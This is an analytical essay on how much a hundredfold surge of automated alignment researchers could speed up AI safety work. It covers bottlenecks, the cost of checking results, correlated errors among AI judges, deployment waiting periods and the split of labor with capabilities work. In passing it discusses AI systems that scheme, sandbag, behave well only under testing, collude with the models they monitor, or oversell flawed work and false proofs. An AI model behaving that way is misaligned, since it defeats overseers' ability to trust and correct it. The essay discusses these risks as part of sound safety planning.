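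Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so the calculation assumes it was a fixed multiple of their training compute. That comes close to assuming the number of full-size experiments never changed, which makes it hard to learn how the companies would trade them for labor. Headcounts included sales and operations staff, and some of the wage figures were guesses. Even a good estimate might not hold after a hundredfold surge, because σ can change as the ratio of labor to chips moves far outside its past range.

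The next table uses the standard formula for combining labor L and compute K,

effort = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

for an invented field that spends half its budget on each. In the limit where σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × K).

| σ | Hundredfold labor, same chips | Progress, as a multiple of a normal year's (logarithmic returns) | Hundredfold labor, ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
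| 0 (strict complements) | 1-fold | 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2 | 18-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 6 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | 11 | 46-fold |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labor can more than double this field's research effort while its chips stay the same. Greenblatt guesses that AutomatedCorp, which has the same total computing budget as NormalCorp, would get a 20-fold speed-up. In this formula, that would require a σ of at least 0.8, so people who find the guess reasonable are assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that labor can substitute for chips at least that well.

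The supply of chips can grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's total computing capacity from AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A developer can also move chips from capabilities research to alignment. The paper cites another estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If alignment received 5% of a company's experimental compute, raising its share to 50% would give it ten times as much without any new chips. In the pessimistic rows of the table, that increase would help far more than the surge in labor.

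But some of the extra chips would have to run the AARs. The base case needs at least tens of thousands of AARs, and every chip that runs one is unavailable for experiments. A developer short of chips might therefore get more alignment progress from a twentyfold surge in labor than from a hundredfold one.

### Alignment work that needs few chips

Jones expects very capable AI to bring the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work, and modest gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments take up much of the work. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Some of it needs chips only to run the AARs, such as working out what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned, proving results about simplified models of AI, or reading through training data or records of an AI system's past behavior. Designing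 a new training method and testing it on the largest models takes many more chips.

A company could run thousands of small-model experiments a day, like the half-hour training runs of the August study, without noticing the cost. But a result on a small model is useful only if it carries over to a large one. The August gains did, while the April method brought no clear improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4. If such failures are common, the cheap experiments will produce a long list of candidate methods, and the expensive full-size tests will determine how fast the field moves.

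The experiments AARs are good at need chips, while the work that needs the fewest chips includes the conceptual research that is hardest for AI. A single discount for the whole field would hide this difference. Suppose the base case's numbers apply separately to empirical and conceptual research. In empirical research, AARs can do 99% of the tasks, chips increase tenfold and σ is 0.5, so the surge counts as 18-fold. In conceptual research, chips don't matter, but AARs can do only half the tasks, so at θ = −1 the surge counts as 4-fold. Under logarithmic returns, empirical research makes about 8 times a normal year's progress and conceptual research about 3 times. Without the limits, each would make 17 times a normal year's progress.

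When several limits apply to the same work, multiplying their discounts usually exaggerates the loss. If AI can do 90% of the tasks at θ = −1, the hundredfold surge in labor counts as 55-fold. Combining that with a fixed supply of chips at σ = 0.5 gives a twofold increase in effort, almost the same as if AI could do every task, because the shortage of chips is so severe. The right order is to calculate how much useful labor the surge supplies, allowing for sequential steps and tasks AI can't do, and then combine that labor with the available compute.

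### Whether AI can lift the limits

Full automation would remove the ceiling that human tasks impose. In Jones's formula, the greatest possible speed-up grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. The actual speed-up still depends on how productive the AI is. In one of Jones's examples, with θ at −1, machines take over all the remaining tasks with the same average productivity as in their existing ones, and research speeds up only 2.25-fold. People might also keep some tasks that AI could do, such as reviewing its results.

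The ceiling may stop mattering before AI can do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that some human tasks always remain but that their share keeps shrinking as AI time horizons grow. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, the paper calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At θ = −1, each doubling therefore raises the ceiling about sixfold. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, so a ceiling that looks low at the start of a surge year could be very high by the end.

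This calculation assumes that a task's length is the only thing that makes it hard for AI. That is plausible for programming but doubtful for fuzzy tasks. A researcher may need only an hour to judge whether an experiment measures the right thing, but an AI that can complete week-long programming tasks could still get it wrong. If alignment research has many short tasks like that, longer time horizons would automate less of it than the 60% suggests.

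Research can also speed up when chips are scarce, because better researchers can learn more from each experiment. They can drop unpromising ideas before testing them, stop failing runs early and get the same information from a smaller model. If AARs learned five times as much from each unit of compute, a fixed supply of chips would have the same effect as one five times larger. At σ = 0.5, the hundredfold surge in labor would then count as nearly 10-fold instead of 2-fold. Prime Intellect's August runs provide some evidence that agents can improve in this way, since the better models differed from the others mainly in how they ran experiments. Still, even careful planners have to test a method on a full-size model to learn whether it works at that size.

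Economists who include bottlenecks in their models still find that AI research could accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors that make one another more productive, with higher output also funding more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

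Results from other models are less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of its simulations, which cover a wide range of assumptions about AI progress. In 80% of the simulations, the tighter constraint is how quickly AI learns to do more work with the same compute, not how quickly it takes over new tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't show whether such shortages would stop the acceleration.

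*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each one-point rise in a broad index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Its rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it finds signs that this is increasing. It also describes how an acceleration could be temporary. If training an AI system requires two processes and AI improves only one, overall efficiency rises quickly until the other process accounts for nearly all the cost, and then progress stalls.

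These models concern the speed of AI progress over several years, long enough for automation to spread and for profits to pay for new chips. They can all be right even if a one-year surge in alignment research reaches a speed limit within its first few months. Faster AI progress could even make that limit more harmful to alignment by bringing about the case that worries Carlsmith, in which the need for human work still slows alignment research but no longer slows capabilities research.

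## Checking the results of automated research

Much of the human work that could slow a surge is checking results. An AAR can produce a finding in an afternoon, but it is useful only if it is right and developers can tell that it is. Capabilities researchers can usually test an idea by training a model and seeing whether it does better. Alignment researchers need to know whether a future AI system will behave as intended when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely test this by putting the system in that position.

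Researchers measure proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or how well a technique works on a weaker model. They then have to judge what the results imply about the system they care about. A surge could produce a hundred times as many proxy results without making that judgment any easier.

### How honest research can mislead

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, describes how automated alignment research could end in disaster even if the agents doing it aren't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers could see strong-looking evidence, become confident that a misaligned system is safe, and deploy it. The paper sets aside cases where scheming agents undermine the research, and cases where the research finds no solution and developers at least know they have failed.

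Their argument starts from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more capable model is probably one of them. Even work that looks well defined involves such decisions. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

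Other sciences have made serious errors of judgment and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an "ether", and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have 18 years to correct a mistake, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

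Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors of judgment to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. As an example, Irving told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength at the board game Go soon learns bad habits that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one.

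Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test to the model it is testing. Later, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The volume of research adds to the problem because people are tempted to build longer arguments when they have more findings to draw on. Suppose 10% of AARs' findings are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. About 2% of the accepted findings are then wrong, however many there are. If a safety assessment needs 50 accepted findings all to be right, and their errors are independent, it has a 33% chance of being sound. If it needs 200, the chance is about 1%.

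An assessment can be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and that each paper's test always gives a reassuring result if the agent isn't scheming and does so half the time if it is. Ten reassuring papers would lower the chance of scheming to 0.1% if they were independent, but by less if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

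Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten tests look reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The chance of scheming is then 9%, and a thousand more papers that depend on the same theory would not change that. Research that raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would lower the chance of scheming to about 1%. So a few AARs that test the shared assumption could be more useful than thousands that rely on it, provided someone has noticed the assumption.

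Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this would happen. They cite AI systems that oversold incomplete work or presented false proofs convincingly, but acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their case is strongest for later stages of automation, when agents both choose the measures of success and try to score well on them.

### A hundred studies that count as nine

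A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what shared errors could do to a surge. It is only an illustration, and Bowkis and colleagues don't use it. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (which here has nothing to do with the share of tasks left to people). The average of n independent studies has 1/n of the variance of a single study. With correlated errors, it has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of that variance. The studies are therefore worth as much as

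n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 100 studies count as about 9 and 1,000 count as about 10. No number of studies can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

No one has measured ρ for alignment studies, but several groups have measured it for AI models that act as judges. This matters because AARs' work will probably need AI reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On the same kind of material, panels of ten people were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges as the nine models were. Changing how the models' votes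 were combined hardly helped.

More capable models may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation was 0.21 for ten judges built from smaller open models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

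The correlations look even worse on forecasting, which is closer to safety assessment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 questions about real events. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models' reasoning is, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, a ρ of 0.1 for research by copies of one model looks optimistic.

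Suppose a study takes 50 researcher-years. The base case's stock of 5,000 researcher-years is then 100 studies, and the surge raises it to 2,100. The table shows the value of each returns curve at the effective number of studies, with no parallelization penalty.

| What the surge adds | Independent errors | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective studies, before and after | 100 → 2,100 | 50 → 95 | 9.2 → 9.96 |
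| Logarithmic returns: doublings gained | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5: increase in total progress | 358% | 38% | 4% |
| Power law, exponent 1: increase in total progress | 2,000% | 90% | 9% |
| Threshold: most independent studies it could require and still be met | 2,100 | 95 | 9 |

At a ρ of 0.1, the surge adds about as much evidence, in proportion, as five months of normal work would add if errors were independent. The choice between a logarithm and a power law then matters very little, because the input to both barely grows. A threshold becomes much harder to meet. If a convincing safety assessment requires the equivalent of 9.9 independent studies, the field has enough once its total stock reaches about 45,000 researcher-years, of which the surge has to add about 40,000, but no surge is large enough if the assessment requires 10.

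This discount is separate from the parallelization penalty λ, which accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. Two AARs can run completely different experiments and still share a false assumption. A forecaster can therefore use λ to estimate how many distinct studies the surge produces, and ρ to estimate how much evidence those studies provide together. ρ matters only for evidence about whether a system is safe. If one AAR finds a better training method, the method works just as well even if all the other AARs shared the same bad idea.

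The formula also assumes that every pair of studies is equally correlated, but a developer can look for different kinds of evidence. Suppose a field already has 1,000 studies with a ρ of 0.1. Another 1,000 of the same kind would add the equivalent of 0.04 independent studies. Ten studies that use a different approach, with a ρ of 0.1 among themselves but no errors in common with the first 1,000, would add the equivalent of 5.3.

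Irving and Pfau are now trying something like this at Resolution, a nonprofit they helped found in 2026. It plans to combine automated mathematics with automated experiments, so that each can expose false progress in the other. Computers can check proofs, and proofs are likely to fail for different reasons than experiments. But Resolution accepts that its theorems will describe simplified models, so someone still has to judge how closely those models resemble real AI systems. Resolution also isn't confident that automation will work in time.

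Diversity can also reduce accuracy if the different sources are less reliable. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of the 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

### Using checkable research to improve the checks

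Carlsmith had already offered a more hopeful view in 2025. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they look at whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue about the work. The categories depend on the available tests, not on how original the idea is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

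Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is normal science and that AI can do a great deal of it, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. Experiments on AI models are also unusually convenient, since researchers can look inside the models and repeat tests at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a brain. Developers could then use this research to improve how they evaluate conceptual work.

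Developers can practice checking research on questions whose answers they already know. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find mistakes they would otherwise miss. With thousands of automated alignment researchers, developers could try many versions of such methods, including ones no human has thought of.

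Another way to check the results is to evaluate the AI that produced them. If people can grade problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Good results would be some evidence that it can also be trusted at difficulty 3. A large surge could let researchers run this test across many subjects and kinds of training.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either approach is ready. Success on easier problems carries over to harder ones only if the two are similar in relevant ways, and developers can't confirm that without a way to grade the harder problems. Breaking a difficult question into simpler parts may also leave some parts that need expert judgment, such as how relevant one experiment is to the next agent. Even if every part has a good answer, existing methods don't provide a way to combine uncertain answers whose errors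 are correlated.

Experiments with people have exposed one weakness of debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy was to present a false argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, which didn't persuade the judge. Irving says researchers still have no good solution. The experiments also give Carlsmith some support, because the team had found and fixed several earlier flaws by running quick experiments of the kind he wants to automate.

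Carlsmith acknowledges that his plan could fail in several ways. Better evaluation methods may not be enough. For example, a large team of people with no physics training probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, however much AI help they had. Scheming AIs could behave well on problems people can grade so that they are trusted with problems people can't, or they could hold back good research they are able to do. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

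His argument is most convincing for the early part of a surge, when AARs can work on evaluation methods that people can test. He is cautiously optimistic that this is enough to build an alignment MVP (AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts). But the final safety assessment is still partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

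### Why people still have to validate the results

Developers might hope to avoid that difficulty by having AARs design new ways to train safe AI systems and checking only how the resulting systems perform on tests. *Automation collapse*, a post on an alignment research forum, argues that this saves less human work than it seems to.

The tests are useful only if an unsafe system would fail them. To be confident of that, people need a good argument about the AARs, their environment, the tests and the resulting systems as a whole. But such an argument amounts to a plan for building safe AI that people had to design and justify, with AI filling in the details, and it deserves as much scrutiny as any other plan.

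People could instead read the AARs' own explanations of why a new method is safe, but checking the unfamiliar science in them may be very hard. Suppose an AAR reports that it made a system misbehave by trying thousands of rewordings of a harmless request. The system may have a dangerous goal, or the AAR may have found a strange input that no user would type. A reviewer has to understand in detail how the AAR caused the misbehavior to decide which explanation is right.

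Automation can still be useful, because people may need to justify a testing scheme only once before AARs use it for thousands of experiments. But the justification may stop holding when the AI systems become more capable, and then people have to do the work again. The post also suggests asking whether the same justification would support a simpler scheme with less automation, which would be easier to analyze and might work with weaker, less risky AI.

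The effort of checking can be treated as a limit on the surge. In the base case, suppose the field's 1,000 human researchers spend all their time checking AARs' work, and that checking it takes 5% of the effort of producing it. They can check 20,000 researcher-years of work in the surge year, a fifth of what the AARs produce. If only the work they have checked counts, the surge is 20-fold instead of 100-fold. AI reviewers could raise the limit, but people would first have to establish how far to trust them.

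### Splitting the surge by how checkable the work is

Checking costs vary so much that a single returns curve for the whole surge is likely to mislead. A better estimate can follow these steps:

1. Sort the planned research by how people would find out that a result is wrong. A project with a score belongs with conceptual research if nobody knows what the score implies about safety.
2. For each part, estimate how much work the AARs can produce and how much of it people can check. Count only the smaller amount.
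3. Choose a returns curve for each part separately. Work with a score needs a curve that flattens when the list of problems runs out.
4. Estimate how correlated the errors are before combining results into a safety assessment. Developers could plant known errors in research papers and record which reviewers miss the same ones. In Kohli's tests, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate.
5. Decide whether safety requires success in every part. If it does, a large gain in one part can't make up for failure in another.

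The next table works through the first three steps with invented figures for the effort that checking takes. As in the base case, each part starts with a stock equal to five normal years of its own work. Its human researchers spend the surge year checking results.

| Kind of research | Cost of checking, relative to producing | Surge counts as | Returns curve | Result of the surge year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
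| Work with a score | 1% | 100-fold | Logarithmic, until the problems run out after two doublings | 8 times a normal year's progress |
| Normal science | 5% | 20-fold | Logarithmic | 9 times a normal year's progress |
| Conceptual research | 50% | 2-fold | One problem of unknown difficulty, spread evenly on a log scale from the present stock to 1,000 times as much | 5% chance of a solution, up from 2.6% in a normal year |

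A forecaster who applied the same threshold curve to the whole surge without allowing for checking would estimate a 44% chance of a solution. If safety depends on the conceptual problem, 5% is the better estimate, regardless of the figures in the other two rows.

Progress in one kind of research can also help another, as Carlsmith hopes. If the first two kinds in the table reduce the effort of checking conceptual work from 50% to 5%, the surge in conceptual research becomes 20-fold and the chance of a solution rises to 23%. If the better methods arrive only halfway through the year, the chance rises to 17%.

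## Decisions that depend on the curve

Some decisions are the same whichever returns curve is right, while others depend on the curve. Both kinds come up when deciding what people should work on before the surge, how long to keep a new model out of capabilities research, and how to split AI labor between capabilities and alignment.

The examples below use the base case without a parallelization penalty. Some also average over a mixture of curves: 50% on logarithmic returns, 25% on a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and 25% on a single problem of unknown difficulty, with the same even spread of difficulty as before. These weights are invented. The curves have different units, so the mixture averages shares, such as the share of a full surge year's gain that comes in the first 90 days. The single problem always gives the same shares as the logarithm, so the mixture effectively puts 75% of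 its weight on logarithmic returns.

### What people should do before the surge

The year ends with a stock of 105,000 researcher-years if the surge happens and 6,000 if it doesn't. If human and AI effort are interchangeable and returns are logarithmic, the progress added by one more researcher-year of human work today is proportional to the fraction by which it increases that stock, which is 1/105,000 with the surge and 1/6,000 without it. The coming surge therefore makes today's research 17.5 times less valuable. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, today's research becomes 4.2 times less valuable, and with an exponent of 1 its value doesn't change. Under the mixture, a researcher-year keeps about a tenth of its value.

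Work that makes the surge 1% more productive adds 1,000 researcher-years, as much as the whole field adds in a normal year. Ten people who spend a year building tools for AARs only have to make the surge 0.01% more productive to match what their own research would have added. This comparison holds under every curve, because the tools and the research both add to the same stock of researcher-years.

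The calculation above adds human and AI effort together, so its result depends on the two being interchangeable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* examines the claim that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", which would make today's work marginal. The calculation leads to much the same conclusion. But AI might instead multiply what people already understand. If the surge's productivity is proportional to the stock at its start, one extra researcher-year raises that stock by 0.02% and so adds 20 researcher-years to the surge.

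Human work can also affect whether the surge happens at all, since developers shouldn't run tens of thousands of AARs if they can't tell whether the AARs are scheming. If some safety work adds one percentage point to the chance that the surge can go ahead, expected progress under logarithmic returns rises by about 0.04 doublings, three times the gain from making the surge 1% more productive. The advantage shrinks to 1.6 times with an exponent of 0.5 and disappears with an exponent of 1, but no smooth curve makes the safety work clearly worse.

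Developers may also need answers before the surge arrives. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work for a world where advanced AI comes soon with work for a world where it comes later. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will receive before its deadline. Problems with early deadlines receive less work in total, so each unit is worth more. The median guesses he collected from colleagues were that early AI was about a fifth as likely as late AI, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work. After adjusting for how well people can foresee what will be useful, he estimated that work on the early problem was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, work on the late problem was about 50% more valuable.

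Suppose that, in the base case, there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system arrives after one normal year, without a surge. Under logarithmic returns, about two-thirds of the value of a researcher-year today comes from that possibility. Early arrival accounts for more than half the value whenever its probability is above 5%. With an exponent of 0.5 the threshold is 19%, and with an exponent of 1 it is 50%. The logarithmic curve therefore devalues human work before a surge the most and also gives the most weight to the chance that the surge comes too late.

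Early work can also set the direction for later work. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong problem. He thought early work that chose a better direction or brought in more people could be worth ten times as much. Ord was considering human labor over several decades. A surge weakens the argument for bringing in people, because doubling the field adds only 1,000 researcher-years a year, or 1% of the surge. But those people are worth more if they check results. If checking takes 5% as much labor as the research, each additional reviewer lets another 20 researcher-years of AARs' work count.

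### Judgment, implementation and starting now

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that funders should stop paying people to implement research and pay for judgment instead. He sorts research tasks into four kinds: running a specified experiment, open-ended technical work within a field, formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question), and deciding which directions matter. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it only to roughly double productivity in formalization, with no larger change within 18 months. He therefore recommends hiring people who can tell which questions are worth pursuing, and building infrastructure that lets them direct many agents.

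The evidence for these two forecasts is uneven. Africa cites several benchmarks for technical work, but calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin. For formalization, he relies on conversations with researchers and on the fact that three of the five research agendas he considered lacked precise questions. His deadline for specified work is March 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though not all of those tasks were well specified. He acknowledges that formalization could suddenly become easier to automate, for instance if someone finds a quick way to derive testable predictions from a proposed definition.

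The base case supports his advice under most curves. If we apply its numbers separately to conceptual research, and assume the surge only doubles the yearly addition there, the stock ends the year at 7,000. Under logarithmic returns, a researcher-year spent on conceptual research today is then worth 15 times as much as one spent on work that AARs multiply a hundredfold. With an exponent of 1, this advantage disappears unless safety depends on solving both parts of the problem.

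In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that people should start automating safety work now. He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out procedures that people designed, from research automation, in which it also comes up with the ideas. When he wrote, he thought AI could already do much of the pipeline work, but he doubted it was ready for research automation.

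One of his examples is a pipeline for using a new model to monitor other models. Before the model arrives, people prepare tests of whether it would collude with the models it watches and whether it underperforms on purpose. Once it passes, it can start work immediately. A model that recognizes tests can pass them by behaving well only while it is being tested, so people should develop techniques for measuring that awareness before they develop the tests that depend on them.

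Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants the head start, because each model could then help make its successor safer. Some preparation also takes months no matter how much AI labor is available, such as improving physical security, changing an organization's habits or getting a company to set aside chips.

People can also start long-term projects for AARs to continue. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that this is worthwhile only if the AARs pursue the project. Researchers who do this therefore have to make their ideas easy to pick up, and they have to persuade whoever will direct the AARs.

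### How much a waiting period buys

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the proposal, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security researchers can still use the new model during those 14 days (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

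If a 90-day wait starts when the surge does, AARs do about 24,700 researcher-years of alignment work before the new model joins capabilities research. This raises the stock of alignment work from 5,000 to 29,700 researcher-years, or 2.6 of the full year's 4.4 doublings. The table shows what share of the full year's gain each wait would allow, and what 90 more days would add after the surge year.

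| Curve | First 14 days | First 60 days | First 90 days | 90 more days at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 19% | 48% | 58% | 7% |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 9% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 4% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Mixture | 16% | 43% | 54% | 9% |

Some wait helps alignment under all the smooth curves, but how long it should be depends on the curve. Logarithmic returns favor even a short wait, because the first days are the most productive. With a known threshold, a wait helps only if the surge reaches the threshold in that time, so a slightly longer wait can be decisive. The surge passes 25,000 researcher-years on day 73 and 50,000 on day 164, so a 90-day wait is long enough to solve a problem that takes 25,000 researcher-years but doesn't help with one that takes 50,000.

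The 58% also requires AARs that are already good at alignment research. If only people can do that research, a 90-day wait adds about 250 researcher-years, which produce less than 2% of the surge year's logarithmic gain. If the AARs are good enough but developers need four weeks to set them up, they lose a sixth of the logarithmic gain from a 90-day wait and all of the gain from a 14-day one.

The rules that apply during the wait could also remove much of the benefit. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers first use a new model only for safety testing, for a fixed period that might start at 10 days and rise to 90. This gives testers time to find problems that appear only over long tasks or in large groups of agents. But if "safety testing" excludes general alignment research, the AARs have to keep running on an older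 model. A developer who doesn't yet trust the new model may reasonably accept that loss.

A wait also delays dangerous systems, but by less than one might expect, because capabilities research continues in the meantime on the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Häggström gets 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six generations of models and no progress during each wait, an assumption he calls optimistic.

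The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar, as expected, because they come from the same model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

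If the 126 days come at the end of the surge year, they add 9% to its logarithmic gain, or 20% if the gain follows an exponent of 0.5. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock think his proposals wouldn't achieve that. Lifland believes that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

When experiments must run in sequence, the first weeks are less valuable and later ones more so. In the earlier example of 20 one-week experiments in a row, a 90-day delay allows 12 and a 126-day delay allows 18. If only the last experiment shows whether the method works, neither delay is long enough by itself. Trammell's ceiling on useful labor has a milder effect. With the ceiling at 20,000 researcher-years a year, the first 90 days supply 43% of the year's logarithmic gain instead of 58%, and 90 more days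 at the end add 11% instead of 7%. A developer could therefore learn more about how long to wait by identifying the longest chain of experiments that safety requires than by fitting a returns curve more precisely.

### Dividing AI labor between alignment and capabilities

Suppose capabilities research is ten times the size of alignment research, with a stock of 50,000 researcher-years and a normal addition of 10,000 a year. A hundredfold surge in both fields then supplies 1.1 million researcher-years, and alignment gets 9% of them. Both stocks grow 21-fold, so their ratio stays the same. The next table shows what happens when a developer moves AI labor from capabilities to alignment.

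| Alignment's share of labor | Doublings of alignment stock | Doublings of capabilities stock | Alignment progress, exponent 0.5 (9% share = 1) | Chance of solving one problem of unknown difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1 | 44% |
| 18% | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 50% | 6.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 68% |

Moving a tenth of the capabilities labor to alignment doubles alignment's stock and reduces that of capabilities by less than a fifth of a doubling. Under the mixture, alignment progress in the surge year rises by 29%. Under every smooth curve, the shift helps alignment proportionally more than it hurts capabilities, because alignment starts much smaller.

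A known threshold can reverse that. If alignment takes 150,000 researcher-years, raising its share of the labor from 9% to 18% turns failure into success. If it takes 50,000, the extra labor is wasted, and if it takes a million, alignment needs 90% of the labor. Someone who expects a threshold that high should put more effort into slowing capabilities than into arguing for a slightly larger share.

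Whether alignment keeps pace depends on how much alignment research each advance in capabilities requires. If each doubling of the capabilities stock requires one doubling of the alignment stock, the original 9% of the labor is enough. If it requires 1.5 doublings, alignment needs about 30%, and if it requires two, 55%.

These ratios follow from the exponents of the returns curves. Suppose capability grows in proportion to its research stock, alignment progress grows with the square root of its stock, and safety requires both to grow by the same factor. The alignment stock must then double twice each time the capabilities stock doubles. If alignment progress is logarithmic instead, doubling the field's total progress could take 25 million researcher-years, so no realistic share is enough and developers have to slow capabilities directly.

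Companies can also move staff to safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100. In the base case, 100 people add 10% to the human field's yearly work but only 0.1% to the surge. If they check results instead, at the same 20 researcher-years each, their contribution equals about 2% of the surge. Their experience in capabilities research might suit them to checking experiments, though probably less to conceptual work.

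### If AI speeds up capabilities research first

The previous calculation assumes that both surges start on the same day. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes one future in which AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032. In another, alignment research speeds up first because a lack of chips holds back capabilities research, and researchers solve key safety problems before anyone needs the solutions.

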